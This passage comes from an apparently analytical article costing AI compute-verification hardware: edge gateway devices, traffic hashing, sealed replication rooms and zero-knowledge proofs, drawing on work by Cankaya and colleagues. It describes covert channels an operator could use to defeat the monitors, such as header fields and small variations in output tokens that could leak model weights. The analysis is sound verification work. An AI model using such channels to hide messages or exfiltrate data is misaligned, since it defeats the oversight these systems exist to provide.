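The parts for the edge devices cost about $15 for each gigabit per second, compared with $12.50 for the FPGA device on an accelerator's network port. The edge devices still cost less per GPU because they handle much less traffic. Even with the hundredfold margin, the edge estimate allows each GPU 0.3 gigabits per second, while one of Rubin's network ports carries 800.

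The sampling estimate assumes hashing only 0.01% of the traffic. Hashing all 204.8 terabits per second would take 512 FPGAs per unit and cost $2.6 million, a fifth of the unit's price. That works out to $10,000 per GPU, about the parts cost of the FPGA device for one port. Hashing all the traffic still wouldn't let anyone block a transfer.

### What the shared designs trust and what they need

The operator and the verifier must both be able to accept any device they share, so the Secure Gateway Device, the edge design by Cankaya and colleagues, avoids any processor that both must trust. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It first overwrites header fields that senders can normally choose freely, such as port numbers, because an operator could hide messages in them. It replaces them with random numbers that both sides help generate, each committing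 to its share before seeing the other's. The device then holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also hashes their contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter on the fibre to the verifier lets the operator check the hashes, as in Cankaya's design for passive taps.

Each side trusts its own processors, and both trust the splitters, which are simple enough to inspect. This would avoid the $22 million of chip scans estimated earlier for a network-link chip that both sides rely on. Both sides also have to trust the guards and inspectors, because the design fails if there is another way out of the building.

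An operator could also leak data through the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each output token by using small variations that checkers have to tolerate. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

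The edge device needs FPGAs or network cards, transceivers, memory, custom boards and optical parts. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that recording a year of outgoing traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is €225 per GPU, about fifty times the cost of the device's parts. They call this a pessimistic upper bound because it includes the full wrapper around every token. Storing 2 bytes per token instead of 200 would cut the cost to about €2 per GPU.

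MIRI's system overview uses the same kind of tap and adds a place to examine the evidence. Cankaya would let both sides inspect only the non-digital parts, mainly splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. Each side would treat every chip from outside its own supply chain as hostile. The paper notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. FlexHEG depends on solving that problem for a much more complicated processor.

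Avoiding it requires more equipment. When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator sends the original data to a sealed room in the data centre, where at least three separate computer clusters repeat the work and compare results. One cluster belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. The site also needs sensors, guards, power-line filters and radio jammers to block hidden signals. Cankaya doesn't give a total cost, but aims for less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

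The paper suggests the sealed room could be as small as three racks. Three Rubin racks would cost $23.4 million, or $117 per accelerator at a site with 200,000 accelerators and $2,340 at a site with 10,000. Small sites might have to share a room, which would require confidential data to leave the building.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its data, could eventually replace the room. Based on figures in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 100 GPUs could prove enough randomly chosen requests from a small, 13-billion-parameter model each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-GPU fleet's work broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 GPUs for the same guarantee, which would add about $750 per accelerator in the fleet at Rubin's all-in cost.

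Repeating the work exactly may have a hidden cost. A commenter on the forum version argued that all software would have to give identical results each time, which would slow honest work as much as cheating. Cankaya answered that most software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them. If exact repeatability slowed a Rubin accelerator by 1%, the lost work would be worth $1,500, about 340 times the cost of the edge parts.
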